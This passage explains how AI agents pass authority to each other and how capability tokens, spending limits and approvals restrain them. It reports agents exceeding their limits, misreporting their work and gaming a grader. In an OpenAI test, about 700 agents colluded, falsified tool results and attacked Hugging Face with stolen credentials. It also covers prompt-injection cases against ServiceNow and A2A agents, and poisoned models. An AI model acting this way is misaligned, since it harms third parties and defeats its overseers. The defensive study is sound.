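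The log wrongly attributes the quotation agent's actions to the buyer. It mentions neither agent and does not show whether the buyer agreed to the handover. The purchasing agent has in effect let the quotation agent impersonate the buyer. Until the buyer's token expires at five o'clock, the quotation agent can use it to read any contract, place an order or give a third agent the same access, and the log will attribute all of this to the buyer.

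*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists seven things that matter when a system decides whether to allow a tool call: the chain of people and agents behind the call, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. In the example, the request contains the operation, target and arguments, and the token supplies the scope and expiry time. But the chain names only the buyer, and there is no evidence of what prompted the request. The server can establish that the buyer is allowed to read the drawing, but not that the buyer wanted the quotation agent to read it.

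The token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues can preserve more of the chain. The purchasing agent would trade its token for a new one that names both the buyer and the agent acting for the buyer. This helps only if the login service offers the exchange and the document server logs the extra name. Even then, the new token would prove only that the login service accepted the handover, not that the buyer did.

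### Bad handovers, misuse and theft

Let P be the set of actions that the buyer permits the quotation agent to take, and H the set of actions that the handover makes possible. The handover is authorised only if

H ⊆ P,

meaning that everything in H is also in P. In the example, P contains one action, reading the bearing drawing, while H contains reading every drawing and contract and placing orders. If the buyer has not approved the receiving agent at all, P is empty, and handing over any authority is unauthorised.

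Security engineers often rely on a related rule called attenuation, under which authority can become narrower but never wider when one party passes it to another. The example follows this rule because the quotation agent received exactly the authority that the purchasing agent had, but this was still far more than the buyer had permitted.

A handover can break the condition in several ways, and some incidents that look similar involve no unauthorised handover. In the table, a sub-agent is an agent given part of another agent's task.

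| What happens | Example | Unauthorised delegation? | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent inherits everything its parent could do | The purchasing agent gives the logistics agent its full token to book one truck | Yes | No |
| An agent hands work to an agent it was not allowed to use | The purchasing agent sends its token to an unapproved quotation agent whose card promises lower prices | Yes | Only if misleading text caused the choice |
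| Hidden instructions make an agent recruit a more privileged one | A supplier's email makes the agent that sorts the post ask the contracts agent for a rival's prices | Only if the company had not allowed the two agents to work together | Yes |
| Someone reuses a stolen token | An intruder copies the token from the quotation agent's records and reads contracts with it | No | No |
| Agents share credentials or tasks on their own initiative | One purchasing agent lends its login for a supplier's website to another that has none | Yes | No |

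Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two maps of an agent system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of information came from. Unauthorised delegation appears on the first map as a link that the principal did not approve. In a confused deputy case, every link on that map may be valid, but text from a source with no authority, such as a supplier's email, has triggered an action. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority.

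Research described in Semiconductor Engineering found that a model may treat text in an agent card as an instruction, so an attacker who writes the card can have users' sensitive data sent to an address they choose. An agent that follows such an instruction is a confused deputy. If it also sends a credential to the attacker's agent, it has delegated authority to a recipient that its principal never approved.

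Theft involves no delegation, but careless delegation makes it easier and more rewarding, because each agent that holds a copy of the buyer's token is another place to steal it from, and a broad token gives a thief more access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running agents. According to NCN Online's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud*, the team showed that an attacker could build an agent that looked legitimate but extracted its own credentials and used them elsewhere. Security MEA reports that these credentials gave access to all the data in the customer's storage for that project, because the platform's default permissions were too broad.

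### What four frameworks leave to the developer

Most developers build agents with a framework, a software kit that runs the model, calls the tools and passes messages between agents. If the framework limits what a sub-agent can do, every developer who uses it benefits. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined whether three such frameworks and MCP's authorisation rules provide any limits by default. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access to tools, so they have a commercial interest in finding that the limits are missing.

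They assume that an attacker has complete control of the model's output, and require that the agent still be unable to exceed the authority someone gave it. The assumption is harsh but sensible for this purpose. If the model decides whether an action is allowed, anyone who takes over the model also takes over the decision. They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy;
- a stolen token that the attacker uses from somewhere else;
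- hidden instructions that lead an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task;
- a sub-agent under an attacker's control that holds more authority than its task requires.

Dantuluri and Sundi first built an agent system modelled on what they regard as common practice. It issued one broad bearer token, passed it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool, and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was close to inevitable because the system had none of the protections they were testing. In their simulation of 2,000 handovers, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 available actions with a bearer token, compared with an average of 1.5 under the authorisation broker they propose. The bearer token figure was also close to inevitable, because they had given the token access to every action at the start.

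The comparison of existing products is more informative, though the methods differed.

| Product | Method | Protection by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it, with a script in place of the language model | None against any of the four threats |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that executes tools | None against any of the four threats |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that executes tools | None against any of the four threats |
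| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 revision | Read the specification | Partial against stolen tokens, none against the other three |

Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software. The test used a script in place of the model, which was reasonable because the test concerned what happens after an attacker has taken over the model, and a script can issue a forbidden tool call every time. LangGraph carried out the calls. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. They found that a developer who adds nothing gets no confinement, meaning no limit that holds when the model itself is under attack. Inspecting code can reveal that a check is missing, but not what the developers of a particular product have added around it, so the finding does not establish that every agent built with these frameworks is unconfined.

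MCP does better because its rules tie each token to one server. The order server would refuse a token that the purchasing agent uses for the catalogue server. Tokens are also short-lived, and software outside the model checks them. But the rules don't require an agent to narrow its authority when it hands work to another agent. The paper's finer ratings for MCP are less dependable because two of its tables conflict. One lists partial support for replacing keys and withdrawing tokens but none for an audit trail, and the other reverses all three ratings. Both tables agree that authority does not narrow at each handover.

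Dantuluri and Sundi cite some supporting work from outside the company by Mellafe Zuvic, who found that LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents do not, by default, check the contents of each tool call against what the agent is allowed to do. Only LangGraph appears in both studies, so the findings on CrewAI and AutoGen still rest on one vendor's reading of the code. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues in which over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered their tools without checking who was calling.

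### A support ticket with instructions for the administrator's agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find and call on one another when one cannot complete a task. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed that someone with very few rights could exploit this feature. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

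Costello set up two of the agents that come with the product. One reads support tickets and sorts them into categories, and the other can read, create and change records. He also created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to submit a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, the agent read the instructions and enlisted the record-keeping agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

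Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, because Now Assist by default gives agents the rights of whoever starts the task. The ticket's author contributed only text, so, as with Hardy's compiler, the request and the authority to carry it out came from different parties. The recruited agent was more powerful because it had tools for changing records, which the sorting agent lacked.

So the sorting agent was a confused deputy. Whether it also delegated without authorisation depends on whose permission counts. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user, who asks for a task, from the operator, the organisation that configures the agent. By default, Now Assist puts agents that serve the same chat channel in the same team and makes them discoverable to one another. An operator that keeps those settings has allowed the agents to work together, though AppOmni says that companies often don't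 realise it. The user, in this case the administrator, only wanted a ticket sorted and was never asked to approve the delegation.

When Costello reported the behaviour, ServiceNow's security team replied that it was intended, and the company updated its documentation. Costello agrees that the software was working as designed, and told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Intended behaviour can still be a poor default, and a customer who relied on the prompt-injection protection would have had no warning.

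The attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person approving each action, a setting customers can change. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, describes individual demonstrations in its write-up but gives no success rate. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack is possible under the settings described, but not of how often it would work against a company that uses those settings.

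### A request for news that ended in a share purchase

In the ServiceNow case, an outsider planted text and waited for an agent to read it. An agent that receives work can also attack the agent that sent it. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported on 3 November that Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 had demonstrated this with two agents connected by A2A. A financial assistant held a user's investment details and could buy shares. It passed questions about market news to a research assistant, which Unit 42 had made malicious.

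A2A lets two agents exchange several messages about one task and retain the context of earlier ones. In one test, the user asked for a briefing on AI market news, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless questions. The financial assistant's replies gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. The research assistant then delivered the briefing as expected.

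In another test, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. Four additional actions appear in the financial assistant's log between the request for news and the reply, but the user of an ordinary chat product would probably see only the reply. This test assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, the sort of information the other test extracted.

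The user's side was authorised to pass the question to the research assistant, but the financial assistant became a confused deputy when it used the user's authority to buy the shares. No agent passed a credential to another in either test. If the earlier conversation had contained a token, though, the same series of questions would also have transferred authority. The quotation agent could obtain the bearing contract in the same way, by asking a series of individually harmless questions.

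Unit 42 says that the demonstrations reveal no flaw in A2A and that the same technique would affect any protocol that keeps a record of the conversation. Its account includes no response from A2A's maintainers. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests, and considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. The pump maker faces the higher risk, because a software firm runs the quotation agent and the pump maker cannot inspect it. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products meant to stop such attacks.

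### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the examples so far, an attacker or a careless setting caused the problem. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents began sharing work and credentials, though neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

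OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model repository.

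The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newer agent. Some agents recruited others, pressing those with little budget left to risk failing their own tests for the benefit of the group. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. When the attack began the next day, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

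TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's own report, which describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of these actions were unauthorised delegation in the strict sense. OpenAI had given each agent computing time and access for its own task, and agents used these for assignments from other agents without OpenAI's permission. But the Hugging Face credentials belonged to other people, and OpenAI had no right to share them, so using them was unauthorised access from the start, whichever agent passed them on. The incident also doesn't fit the confused deputy pattern well, because no outsider was steering the agents towards its own purpose.

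Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached several internal computer clusters, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its software packages were clean. This finding matters to companies like the pump maker, which download models from the site. Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers at the time. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account from the company, which said that the customer content accessed was limited to five datasets, whose names suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test. The only customer records the intruder read were operational data about search queries. The METR team did not check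 the extent of the damage because this was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded a month later that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the group had already worked out how to produce the strings that would count as proof. According to their written reasoning, the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, and hoped to find details of it at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents gave other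 reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or gaining shared computing resources.

This explanation depends on what the agents wrote while working, which may not be a full or faithful account of what caused their behaviour. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 agent transcripts, far too much text to read in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself produced about 5% of the activity in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team as saying that it noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was "not confident we would have detected it". At least 96 of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out better-hidden cases. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including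 all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at almost the same moment. The investigators could not establish why, and because the agents stopped, nobody can say what they would have done with the information they were looking for.

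## Limiting what an agent may do and pass on

Any agent that read the credentials one of OpenAI's agents posted to the message board could use them. A company can instead give each agent a permission that works only for that agent and only for stated actions, and have a separate program check every action against it. This limits the damage the model can do, but doesn't make the model trustworthy.

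### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

An agent must be designed to stay within its permissions even if an attacker controls the model, which is the rule Dantuluri and Sundi used to judge frameworks. The model can therefore propose an action, but a program outside the model has to allow or block it. Telling the model to "always ask before deleting" does not meet this standard because, as Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, the instruction is only more text for the model, which may fail to follow it or follow other text instead.

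The rule covers both poisoned models and prompt injection because the program checks the proposed action, whatever its cause. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes an €80,000 order with an unknown supplier. The cause could be a backdoor from the data vendor's traces, a hidden sentence in a catalogue or a simple mistake. In each case, the program refuses the order because the supplier is not on the company's list and the amount is too high. The pump maker therefore gets some protection even from a backdoor that no scanner can find. However, the program also lets a permitted order through when a poisoned model proposes it.

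### From the buyer's request to a checked order

A capability is an unforgeable permission for a stated action on a stated resource, usually with limits and an expiry time. Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorisation broker, a program that stands between agents and tools and handles such permissions. In the pump maker's case, it would work as follows:

1. The buyer logs in, and the broker issues the purchasing agent a signed token that lists what the agent may do for the buyer.
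2. When the purchasing agent hands over part of the work, it asks the broker for a new token for the receiving agent. The broker applies attenuation, the narrowing rule: Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent).
3. The new token names the receiving agent, which has to prove its identity each time it uses the token. A copy is useless to anyone who cannot do so.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker. It checks the signature, the holder, the expiry time and the limits, and whether the company has withdrawn the token. No language model takes part in the decision.
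5. The broker logs the call with the whole chain of agents, starting from the buyer.

The purchasing agent might hold the first three permissions below and pass on the last two.

| Holder | Action | Resource | Limits | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Place orders | Three approved suppliers | €50,000 an order, €200,000 a month | 24 hours |
| Purchasing agent | Read | All bearing drawings | None | 24 hours |
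| Purchasing agent | Book trucks | Approved carriers | €3,000 a booking | 24 hours |
| Quotation agent | Read | One bearing drawing | One use | 1 hour |
| Logistics agent | Book trucks | One approved carrier | One booking, up to €1,500 | 4 hours |

The narrowing rule alone does not produce such a tidy table. If an attacker controls the purchasing agent, it can request a token for the quotation agent that allows everything it holds itself, and the request obeys the rule. The company also needs a policy on which agents may receive which permissions. *AGENTCAP*, a system built at Virginia Tech by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), has one. The policy names the types of agent that may delegate to each other and limits the number of handovers. For a parent token with action a, resource r, budget b, expiry e and remaining number of handovers d, the child's token must satisfy

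a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The last condition ensures that every chain ends. But the resource has to stay the same, so the purchasing agent could not narrow its permission for all drawings to just one. The policy would have to provide a separate capability for that drawing. Muruaga's system can also narrow resources, because it gives the child only what both the parent's permissions and the child's own role allow.

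Tying a token to its holder is only as secure as the proof of identity. When Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present the victim's identity along with the stolen token, the broker accepted the token.

### Token exchange, macaroons and Biscuit

OAuth token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues, sends every handover through a central login service, which can refuse it or issue a narrower token. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, writes that the new token carries no record of the original chain, but Muruaga notes that the standard allows the acting parties to be listed one inside another. McGuinness (2026), in the proposed extension *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that systems do this inconsistently. Each handover also requires a network request, which *CAPMAS* (2026) considers too slow for chains of agents.

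Macaroons, introduced by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. They use an HMAC, a hash that can only be computed with a secret key. The issuer combines its key k with the token's identifier, and each added condition c then goes into a further hash that uses the previous result as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(k, id), s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

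Suppose c₁ is "drawings only" and c₂ is "this one drawing, until 11:00". The purchasing agent sends the quotation agent the identifier, both conditions and s₂. The document server has k, so it can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has changed the conditions. The quotation agent can add a third condition, but removing c₂ would require s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂. Anyone who holds the token can use it unless a condition restricts it to a named holder.

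Every server that checks macaroons has to know the secret key, so, as Prakash points out, it could also forge them. This drawback matters little inside the pump maker, but the company would not want to share its key with the software firm that runs the quotation agent.

Biscuit, a newer format, solves this with digital signatures. Each handover adds a signed block, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain without being able to forge a token. A Biscuit token can also contain rules in a small logic language, such as "the supplier is on this list and the amount is at most €50,000". But Biscuit does not define how one company's server identifies which agent a key belongs to, or how MCP and A2A should carry the token. Prakash's protocol defines both and adds 340–380 bytes per handover.

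The pump maker could use token exchange inside the company, where it runs the login service, and Biscuit for agents at other firms. Neither limits an agent unless the server that receives the token enforces the token's conditions.

### The largest possible loss

Suppose the pump maker has €3 million in cash and credit, and an attacker gains full control of the purchasing agent's model. The table shows how much the agent could spend as the company adds limits.

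| Limits in force | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|
| None | €3 million in one order, to any supplier |
| Three approved suppliers, €50,000 an order | €3 million in 60 orders |
| The same, plus €200,000 per calendar month | €200,000 a month, but €400,000 in the 24 hours around the end of a month |
| The same, plus €200,000 in any 30 days | €200,000 in any 30 days |

A limit on each order gives little protection by itself, because an attacker can split a large purchase into small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with payments too small to require a person's approval. Splitting succeeded in every trial without a limit on the total, and adding that limit stopped it every time.

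The 24-hour expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten token stays useful. It does not reduce the amounts in the table, since an agent can place four orders in a minute. If the company issues a new token every morning, the attacker can spend another €200,000 the next month, so the final loss depends on how soon somebody notices.

These figures are for spending, and the loss is usually smaller. The three suppliers are real firms, so the pump maker would receive bearings it could use, return or resell. The list also prevents outsiders from having the agent pay them directly, although they might work with a supplier or get the agent to use a different bank account.

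### Five sub-agents and one monthly limit

Suppose the purchasing agent creates five sub-agents, for bearings, seals, castings, motors and packaging, and gives each a copy of its order permission. Each copy allows €200,000 a month, the same as the parent's token, so every copy satisfies the narrowing rule. But the rule only limits each sub-agent's token to what the parent's allows and doesn't limit their combined spending, so the five can spend €1 million a month together, or €1.2 million if the purchasing agent keeps using its own token.

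Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions and named limits on combined use as one of the two main unsolved problems. New designs can still have this gap. Prakash's tokens include a spending ceiling, but Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the ceiling applies to each token separately and that another program has to track the total.

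One remedy is to split the budget, so that the children's limits add up to no more than the parent's:

B₁ + B₂ + … + B₅ ≤ B(parent).

The parent must also give up whatever it hands over. An equal split gives each sub-agent €40,000, so none of them could place a €50,000 order, even though the buyer allows it. The purchasing agent could give more to bearings and less to packaging, but it would have to guess each need in advance, and one sub-agent couldn't use money left with another.

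The other remedy is a shared counter. All five tokens refer to one monthly total, and the broker checks each order against the limit and adds it to the total before letting it through. The check and the addition have to happen as a single step. Otherwise, if the total is €170,000 and two sub-agents submit €30,000 orders at the same moment, both may pass and bring the total to €230,000.

Zhu and Wang prove that no design gets the advantages of both a shared counter and a split budget. If a network failure cuts two agents off from each other and from the counter, neither can safely spend money that both might claim. With a split budget, each can keep spending its own share. The pump maker's orders are large and rarely urgent, so a shared counter suits it better, and an agent that cannot reach the counter should wait.

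A lost message can lead agents to exceed a spending limit even when the budget was divided correctly. Suppose two sub-agents each receive €50,000 from a budget of €100,000. The castings agent spends its share. The bearings agent sends an order but gets no reply, so the system assumes that the order failed and returns the €50,000 to the budget. The castings agent spends that too. Then the supplier confirms the bearings order, bringing total spending to €150,000. Zhu and Wang would keep the money reserved until the supplier's system confirms what happened, however long that takes. They tested their design with simulated crashes and repeated messages, but not in a working payment system.

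Small programming errors can also defeat a budget limit. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that moves part of a parent's budget to the child. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to a child.

### What the broker's results establish

Dantuluri and Sundi report an average of 1.5 reachable actions with their broker, against 8,100 with a bearer token. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they gave their simulated sub-agents, so it shows that the broker enforces its own rule, but not that a company could define tasks so narrowly. Their more useful finding is that the number of reachable actions stays the same with the broker as the company adds tools, but grows with every new tool under a bearer token.

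Dantuluri and Sundi also attacked the broker directly. It resisted 11 planned attacks, such as removing a condition or using an expired token, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. The rejected tokens are weak evidence, because almost any sound design would reject a randomly guessed signature. They have not released the broker's code. They also did not use a live language model or measure any work, so their results do not show how many useful tasks the limits would prevent.

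### Permitted actions that do harm together

The purchasing agent may read suppliers' quotes and send email. Together these permissions let it forward one supplier's quote to another supplier, and a broker that checks each call separately would not detect the problem. Muruaga's system therefore keeps a record of the session and a list of forbidden pairs of actions. If the agent has read confidential documents, for example, the system blocks any later attempt to send a message outside the company. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and then sending the copy. The system also compares each action with a purpose that the user declares at the start.

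Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can cause a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair on the list and the system checks actions one at a time. The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list. The full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

Muruaga imitated a model under an attacker's control using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly, after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted. The experiment is therefore relevant to poisoned models as well as to prompt injection.

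| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting files or emails | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same kind of action as the user's own task, so the system could not tell the two actions apart. The other four exploited a pair missing from the list.

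The protection prevented some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the system lowered the share of user tasks completed from about 84% to 70%, a drop of 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions the system would otherwise refuse. Without approvals, the success rate on banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 50.0%.

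The pump maker would find the forbidden pairs hard to apply, because its purchasing agent has to both read quotes and email suppliers. Muruaga's system allows an exception when the declared purpose requires both actions, but this would also let the agent leak a quote. The company would need finer categories, such as "read supplier A's quote" and "write to supplier B". The record also covers only one session. In Muruaga's tests, an attack got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another, which an agent with a memory could do easily.

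### Checking where a payment detail came from

A payment can meet every other rule and still go to a bank account that an attacker supplied. To prevent this, *AGENTCAP* tracks the sources of protected details, such as the recipient of a payment. The company marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and chosen fields in its own systems, and others as untrusted, such as the text of emails. If a protected detail appears only in untrusted sources, the system refuses the call.

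Suppose a supplier emails details of a new bank account, and the purchasing agent proposes a payment to it. The system finds the account number only in the email, so it blocks the payment. The same payment would go through if someone in the accounts department had confirmed the change and entered it in the supplier register.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent with two OpenAI models, the older GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4.

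| Benchmark and model | Attack success without the system | Attack success with the system | Fall in task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The zeros for GPT-5.4 are partly due to the model. The experiment was meant to test the same protection with both models, so the gaps that let some attacks through with GPT-4o were probably still there with GPT-5.4. An attacker who had poisoned the model could target those gaps. Some successful attacks changed a detail that the policy did not protect, and others used a field nobody had marked as untrusted. In a third group, the attacker only wanted the agent to give the user a false answer, which involves no tool call. The purchasing agent could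 likewise falsely tell the buyer that a rival's bearings had failed inspection and let the buyer make the wrong choice.

The researchers ran each setting only once and wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks. They did not adjust the policies afterwards, but a company rarely knows its agents' tasks so well in advance. Muruaga, too, wrote the rules and ran the tests for his own system, so independent results would be valuable for both.

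### Misuse within the limits

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked the confused-deputy attack. The broker compares an action with the token's limits, so it stops an agent that tries to exceed them but not one that does harm within them. A narrower token leaves the agent fewer ways to do harm, but the agent can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has.

Besides the attempts to steal data, Muruaga ran 510 InjecAgent attacks that tried to do harm with a single action, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full list of forbidden pairs. His design does not judge whether a permitted action is the right one, and he explicitly leaves that problem out of scope.

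Capabilities solve one form of the problem. In a capability system, a user of Hardy's compiler would have passed it both the output file's name and permission to write to that file. The compiler would have used that permission instead of its own, and the attack would have failed because the user had no permission to write to the billing file. Similarly, the pump maker can require the quotation agent to supply its own permission with any request for a contract. The quotation agent has no such permission, so the purchasing agent cannot send the contract. The scaffolding has to enforce this, because the model might otherwise use the purchasing agent's own permission.

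These limits do not help when the agent misuses a permission within its intended purpose. Suppose the purchasing agent's poisoned model favours one of the three approved suppliers, which charges 4% more than the best offer. Every order is under €50,000, the monthly total stays within the €200,000 budget, and the bank account comes from the company's register. If the agent spends the whole budget this way, the pump maker overpays by about €7,700 a month, or €92,000 a year. The limits prevent a loss of €3 million, but all the systems above would approve these orders.

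The company can reduce this loss by taking part of the decision away from the model. An ordinary program could compare the quotes and hold any order if another approved supplier offered the same part for at least 2% less with the same delivery date. The program would have to receive the quotes directly from the suppliers, because a poisoned model could misreport them. The comparison would be harder for castings, where quality and reliability matter and no simple rule ranks the offers.

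### When the limits do not fit the work

Agents are useful partly because they can handle situations nobody planned for, but this also makes their permissions hard to write. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that agents take actions nobody listed in advance, while a token's contents stay fixed once it is issued. They recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach and reusing a company's existing rules for employees, instead of listing every allowed action. The pump maker, for example, already gives its human buyers spending limits and a list of approved suppliers.

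The tests suggest that the quality of the policy matters as much as the software that enforces it. Muruaga, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao at Virginia Tech, compared their systems with Progent, an earlier program that restricts agents' tool calls. With policies written by hand, Progent blocked every attack that Muruaga tried and completed about as many tasks as his own system. The Virginia Tech researchers had a language model write Progent's policies for each task. With GPT-4o, the agent then completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% under *AGENTCAP*, because the generated rules often refused values that the model had not allowed for. The two comparisons used different models and versions, so they do not show how much of the difference was due to who or what wrote the policy.

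Policies written by hand can also be wrong. A program that checks *AGENTCAP*'s policies for conflicts found that the rules for a customer-service agent made one permission impossible to obtain. A mistake like this can affect the agent's other permissions too, because the system lowers an agent's trust score after every refusal. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% each time. After three refusals it is 0.27, below the threshold of 0.3, and the agent loses all its permissions. A purchasing agent that tried in good faith to place three orders just above the limit would stop working.

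The pump maker could first run the checks without enforcing them, using a mode in Muruaga's system that logs actions outside the declared purpose but lets them through. After a month, the company would know how often its agent needs a fourth supplier or an order above €50,000, and could adjust the limits before enforcing them. During that month it should keep the spending limits in force, since the agent would otherwise have no protection.

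All three systems make a decision in well under a millisecond, while a language model often takes seconds to propose an action, so computing time, at least, is not a serious objection to using them.

### Approvals that nobody reads

When an action falls outside the limits, the system can ask a person to approve it, but this works only if the person reads the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that poor review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure, so a system should not treat it as a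 sign of growing trust.

An attacker can exploit an approver by sending many requests. In simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, this attack always succeeded when the system did not limit the number of requests, and succeeded in roughly half of the trials when it did. The approver was simulated, so these rates may not hold for real people.

Even a careful person may lack the information needed to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be part of the action itself. For instance, a buyer who approves an email to supplier B may not know that the agent has just read supplier A's quote.

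Many commercial agents instead offer a second language model as the reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that a second model was often the only alternative to asking the user, and that users had little or no control over it. Such a reviewer may save time, but it breaks the design rule, because text that misleads the first model may also mislead the second.

Firm limits can reduce the number of approval requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The pump maker's spending limits could also reduce requests if orders within them went through automatically and a buyer saw only the exceptions. But with fewer requests, security depends more on the limits. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, attacks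 succeeded in 31% of sessions under a policy that prompted users only about amounts and new payees, mostly through actions allowed without a prompt. When the purchasing agent does need approval, the order system should write the request, using its own records of the competing quotes and the supplier's bank account, because a compromised agent could describe a bad order as a good one.

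## Authorising agents that buy and sell between companies

Inside the pump maker, one login service can issue every credential and one broker can check every action. Neither controls the bearing supplier, which may answer enquiries through its own sales agent. When the supplier receives a message sent in the name of the pump maker's purchasing agent, it can't examine that agent's model, instructions or memory. The pump maker can't examine the sales agent's either. Each company has to judge from outside whether the other's agent is authorised to commit that company to a price and a quantity.

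A supplier and a pump maker can both lose if they misjudge whether the other's agent was authorised to make a deal. The supplier may make 2,000 bearings for an order that the pump maker then disowns. The pump maker may turn down other offers because of a discount that the supplier later refuses to honour.

### What companies have put into use

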